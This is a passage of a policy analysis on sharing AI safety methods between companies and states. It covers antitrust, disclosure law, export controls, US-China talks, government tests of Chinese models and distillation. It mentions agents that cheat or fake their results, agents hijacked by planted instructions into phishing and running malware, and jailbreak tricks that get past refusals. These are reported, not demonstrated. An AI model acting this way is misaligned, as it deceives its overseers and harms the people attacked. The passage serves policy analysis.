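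In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this concern. He wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure and links to Amodei's September essay. Altman said he hoped companies could agree on common limits. Zarkesh notes that OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

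The losses are not a safety method and do not reveal how OpenAI trained its models, so B can see the drop in the graph but can't reproduce it. OpenAI therefore did roughly what A would do by announcing its agent's cheating rate and keeping the fix secret. But A's announcement would attract customers, while OpenAI's mostly informs competitors and regulators.

Perplexity has practical problems as a common measure. Mowshowitz points out that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Anthropic could not run OpenAI's test without a copy of the private code. OpenAI admits that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

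Anthropic responded less warmly than OpenAI did to Amodei. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure and hoped other companies would follow, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. He says Anthropic has stated a preference for tests of capabilities but has not named a specific alternative. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Nathan Calvin strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report contains equivalent figures for Anthropic's models, though he says he has no private information. If Calvin is right, Anthropic disclosed the same kind of number to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, within a few months of OpenAI's public disclosure.

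### What antitrust law allows

American companies have a further reason for caution, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether the companies had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

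An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if its motive is good. If A and B promised never to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both could afford safety research, a court could treat this as price fixing. Companies also cannot rely on public safety as a defence under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

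Exchanging a filter, a set of tests or an incident report would probably come under the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good case if the exchange improved their products and they kept competing. The antitrust risk increases if the engineers also discuss prices, customers or release dates, and increases further if the companies attach a promise to slow down. Suppose company A gives company B its biological weapons filter, and both agree to release no new model until each has installed it. A court might allow the sharing of the filter but still treat the promise as a restriction on output.

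Felstead applies this distinction to four ways of pausing AI development when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

| Kind of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output |
| One auditor tests every company's models and tells all of them when to pause | Still a risk, though the companies have a better argument for the rule of reason |
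| A law requires the pause | None |

OpenAI's Charter raises a similar problem. The company could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI. But it also promises to assist that project, which would presumably require the project's consent. Felstead thinks the result could count as an anticompetitive agreement.

Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust law can deter companies from useful cooperation. The carmakers' 1969 settlement gives AI companies' lawyers a reason to be careful. Until 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had joint guidelines that acknowledged that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. He recommends new official guidance, and laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research.

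The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is one possible model. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government of their project, anyone who sues successfully can recover only their actual loss in damages, instead of the triple damages antitrust law normally allows. If an exchange of methods cost customers $100 million, the companies would owe $100 million instead of $300 million, plus legal costs in either case.

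The question became urgent after Amodei's essay. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that a lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

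Other critics think the companies do not need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with differing degrees of protection and oversight. The matter was still unsettled in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough or the agencies should issue clearer guidance.

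Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a narrower, bipartisan bill in July to exempt AI companies that share information about threats. The bill would protect much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange, but it apparently wouldn't cover sharing remedies.

Most of this dispute is about companies slowing down together, which is legally much riskier than exchanging a filter. Antitrust law is therefore a weak excuse for refusing to share any safety method, especially for a company that has never asked the Department of Justice whether it would challenge an exchange. A company can ask by describing the planned exchange to the department under a procedure called business review, though the answer would not prevent a private lawsuit.

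### What companies must disclose by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

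A company may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, as well as details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. B might therefore learn that A uses a filter to block help with biological weapons and that outside experts tried to get past it. B might also learn that A removed a passage about the filter's training to protect a trade secret, but it would not learn enough to build the filter itself.

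The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards. The AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive.

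The European approach lets the regulator see inside several companies, which no competitor can do. An official who has read the reports from both A and B may see that B's filter is much weaker and demand a better one, without telling B how A's works. Suppose the official gives B six months, but B would need a year and $30 million to develop a comparable filter alone. B then has a strong reason to license A's, and A can earn money from a filter that its own customers would hardly have paid for.

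## How company secrecy and rivalry between states affect each other

An American official who wants Chinese AI systems to be safer cannot hand over company A's fix for cheating agents, because the fix belongs to A. If A has kept it secret, the official may not know it exists. Governments can exchange only what they own, what companies have published and what companies agree to release. But governments influence what companies release, because export controls, official safety tests and accusations of copying change what a company gains by keeping a method secret.

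### What the two governments can exchange

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The last official AI talks had been in Geneva two years earlier (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The delegations there were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

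In early September the United States and China were preparing for talks led by the US Treasury, the first devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". After the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

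None of these plans mentions a training method or a filter. They fit the view of Bucknall and colleagues that rival governments can share common protocols at fairly low risk, but they also reflect how little else officials have to offer. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), writes some of its own tests and could share those. But it does not build frontier models, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal a company's trade secrets without authority. If an American AI agent attacked Chinese computers, US officials could use the incident channel to warn Beijing, but the company that built the agent would have to provide any advice on stopping it.

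Company staff have joined less official meetings. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023. Researchers from several American developers and academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also attended the 2025 conference that led to *The Singapore Consensus*. That document sets out research problems, so an employee could contribute to it without revealing how their company had solved any of them. An employee would need the company's permission, and possibly the US government's, to explain a solution.

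### How publication changes a method's legal status

American export controls cover information as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations generally exempt technology and software that the owner has made public without restricting further distribution. A related exemption covers research whose results the researchers intend to publish. Proprietary technology remains under the regulations, but most of it needs no licence unless it is on a control list or the Commerce Department specifically requires one.

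If the department required a licence for A's fix, A would need one to explain the fix to a company in Beijing. It would also need one to explain the fix to a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa in its own California office, because the law treats that conversation as an export to China. If A had already published the fix, it would need no licence for either conversation. Private sharing therefore has the drawback that telling one Chinese company about a fix can be legally harder than publishing it.

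Publishing has also protected whole models from export restrictions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, open-weight models have so far avoided these restrictions because nobody can contain their distribution after release. The legal position of a model that stays on its developer's servers is much less clear.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The department did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied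 on the kind of letter it had previously used to block chip sales to China, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company.

Rozenshtein thinks such a control is easiest to justify when it applies to a model's weights. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected its foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access because the law traditionally did not cover it. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the order as extending controls from transfers of technology to mere use.

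The two sides disagreed about how well a safeguard worked. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's guardrails in a way that could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the trick was narrow and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in other public models. Rozenshtein called the facts "murky". An outside reviewer with access to both the filter and the trick could have helped establish them.

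The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The think tank Center for American Progress argued in August that the order had turned a voluntary framework for powerful models into de facto licensing, and an October article on the legal site Lawfare used the same description. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted in June that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

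A company that fears a similar order for its research has a reason to publish early, before anyone can demand a licence. But a company that needs the government's goodwill may avoid publishing anything an official could later call a gift to China. The order may also have hurt American sales abroad. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off.

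### National security as a reason for secrecy

Rivalry with China gives a company a more respectable reason for secrecy than protecting sales. This reason is often sound for methods that make models more capable, because Chinese developers can read published papers too. It is much weaker for methods that only make models harder to misuse. If a Chinese company installed Company A's biological weapons filter, Americans would also be safer.

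A's fix for cheating agents is a harder case, because it makes agents more useful as well as more honest. A could reasonably say it does not want China's military to have the fix. But if company B is also American, this justifies keeping the fix from B only if A thinks Chinese spies would steal it from B. An outside audit of B's security could test whether that is likely. If B passed and A still refused to share the fix, A would probably be protecting its sales.

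Governments can also cite national security to withhold safety evidence from the public. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Whatever the instruction covered, CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models within the next two months, publicising weaknesses in a rival country's AI.

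### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The results, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, favoured the American models heavily:

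- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
- With a common trick for getting past refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 per cent.

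The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a reason to buy American. He said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Chinese models did better on some later tests. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model, which also refused most of a set of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used known tricks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

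In its comparison of American and Chinese models, CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, with their filters switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek may use in their own services. CAISI acknowledges that testing the Chinese models through those services might have given different results, especially for safeguards.

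This is a fair comparison for a business that plans to download a Chinese model, because the business will get the bare model. It is less useful for judging whether American developers have better training methods, because part of the gap may come from filters, which a user could add to a Chinese model too. A comparison of training methods would need bare models on both sides, and would report the results for an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, separately from those for models behind filters.

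Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this comparison of ability.

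Officials have used both the weaknesses and the strengths of Chinese models as arguments against them. In 2025 Lutnick stressed how far DeepSeek lagged. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warned that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cited NIST's judgement that a Zhipu model was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, and added that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The two arguments are compatible, since a capable model with weak safeguards is more dangerous than a less capable one, but both also favour American suppliers.

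### The charge of protectionism

Many American businesses use cheap Chinese open-weight models, so restrictions on such models would help the companies that sell closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics including Sacks fear regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that American developers are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage.

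Amodei responds that open-weight models are harder to keep safe. Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI denies opposing open models and has released some itself. Its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework under which the United States could evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI had not explained in detail how openness would work within such a framework.

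Amodei's technical point is correct, and the danger is real. According to the House committees, public reports say that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But a rule that reduces this danger can still protect an incumbent. For example, a rule requiring every developer to spend $10 million a year on outside testing would have taken nearly 10 per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, but only about 0.03 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. A small American developer would have the same problem as Z.ai.

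Bessent has said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, proposes testing Chinese models and publishing the results, then writing standards that apply to every model, and finally using the test results to justify restrictions. The official expects no current Chinese model to come close to passing, and suggests testing jointly with allies so that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the restrictions as protectionism. Joint testing would make the measurements more credible, but it would not settle whether the pass mark was reasonable, particularly if American developers helped to set it, as the article recommends.

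Restrictions would also have drawbacks for safety. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since outsiders can study and modify an open model much more freely than a closed one.

Secrecy about safety methods strengthens the charge of protectionism. If a law required a safeguard that only one company knew how to build, that company's trade secret would keep competitors out of the market. A company that asks for a strict standard could answer much of this criticism by publishing the method for meeting it or licensing it to anyone at a modest price. Open-weight developers would still object if the standard required a filter that users cannot remove, because no published method can guarantee this for a model that people run themselves.

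### Cooperation against copying

Competing American AI companies have found it easier to cooperate against model copying in China than to exchange safety methods. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about distillation that broke their terms of service.

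*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the American security think tank CNAS, explains why one company can miss such a campaign. The copier spreads its questions across several developers, cloud providers and resellers, so each sees only part of it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. CNAS proposes that companies convert suspicious prompts into hashes, which are short codes that match when the prompts match. The companies could then compare codes without revealing the prompts. Uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law has slowed this kind of exchange.

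Anthropic says that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One researcher estimates that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of this would exceed one of the main training datasets for DeepSeek's R1 model "by orders of magnitude". Epoch AI, a research group, puts that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, so a third of the total would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is closer to one order of magnitude. That is still a lot of data, but the amount copied does not show how much the models improved. CNAS explains that measuring the improvement would require training the same leading model twice, with and without the copied answers.

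American and Chinese sources disagree about how to describe distillation and how much it matters. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into routine industrial use. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of it might amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

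Relative gains can explain why the companies cooperate. If company A warns company B about a Chinese company that is copying their work, A loses almost nothing to B, and both protect their lead over the copier. If A gives B its fix for cheating agents, however, B catches up with A. Companies can evidently handle the legal and practical problems of sharing when it protects their own business, so those problems do not fully explain why they share so few safety methods.

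Distillation also gives American companies a reason to publish safeguards, because a copier can gain a model's abilities without its filters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If he is right, Kimi K3 may be an example of this, although Moonshot could also have left safeguards out of a model it built without distillation. An American company that cannot stop the copying could at least publish its safeguards, which would make it easier for a willing copier to add a good filter.

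### What Chinese developers publish

The former State Department official overgeneralizes in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* by writing that Chinese developers neither test their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of safeguard models that anyone, including competitors in other countries, can download and use without asking Alibaba. The models classify prompts and answers in 119 languages and dialects as safe, controversial or unsafe. One version checks an answer while another model is still writing it, so a developer can stop a dangerous reply partway through.

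DeepSeek included safety tests in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It rated the bare model's safety as moderate, similar to that of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said safety was considerably better with the risk controls it runs around the model. These are DeepSeek's own tests, and in CAISI's tests the bare model did much worse than competitors' models. But if DeepSeek is right about its controls, an evaluation of downloaded weights will miss part of its safety work.

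Chinese companies vary in how much they publish, as American ones do. Z.ai, for example, reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. Releasing a model's weights also does not explain the methods used to train it. An American engineer can download GLM-5.2 and confirm that it resists hijacking better than other open models, but may not be able to work out which part of its training caused this.

### Would publishing cost a state nothing?

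*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, argues that states should publish their alignment methods, including code and training procedures, and keep methods for building more capable models secret. If the United States found a better way to detect deceptive answers and classified it, its rivals would carry on with less safe systems, and somebody could still lose control of one. If it published the method, everyone would be safer and the United States would keep its lead in capabilities. The post concludes that publishing "costs nothing strategically", because alignment methods do not help anyone win wars or build better products.

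Much of the evidence about customers contradicts this. Businesses want agents that follow instructions, and Lutnick used the safety of American models to sell them. If Z.ai learned how American developers resist attacks so well, its models would become more attractive to foreign customers. The author concedes that some methods, such as human feedback, also improve capabilities, and proposes leaving out the details that matter for capability and accepting a small downside where that is impossible.

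A commander will not give an important task to an AI agent that may fake its results, so A's fix could help a rival's military use AI more widely. The post also predicts that openness would reduce the danger of AI-enabled dictatorship by letting citizens oversee what states build. But a model that does what its operator intends is also useful to a censor, and a government could retrain a filter for weapons recipes to block political criticism.

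The author's recommendation can survive these objections if the benefits of publishing are larger than its costs. Suppose publishing a method would cost American companies $500 million a year in foreign sales, and that an accident with a Chinese model would do $100 billion of damage in the United States. Publishing is worthwhile for the country if it lowers the yearly chance of such an accident by more than

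500 million ÷ 100 billion = 0.5 percentage points.

A method that lowered the chance by one percentage point would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage a year, twice what it cost. Military uses would raise the cost, and a state that cared mainly about its lead might refuse even if the benefit were greater than the cost. The benefit would also be small if Chinese developers ignored the method, or if users could easily remove it from an open-weight model. Users would probably find it harder to undo a method that keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data than to remove a filter.

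Even when publishing a method benefits the country, the company that owns it bears most of the cost. In this example, the government could pay the owner $600 million a year for the right to publish. The owner would be $100 million better off than if it had kept the method secret, and the public would still be $400 million ahead. Officials would then have their own method to bring to talks with China, and once they published it, American companies could explain it to Chinese engineers without an export licence.
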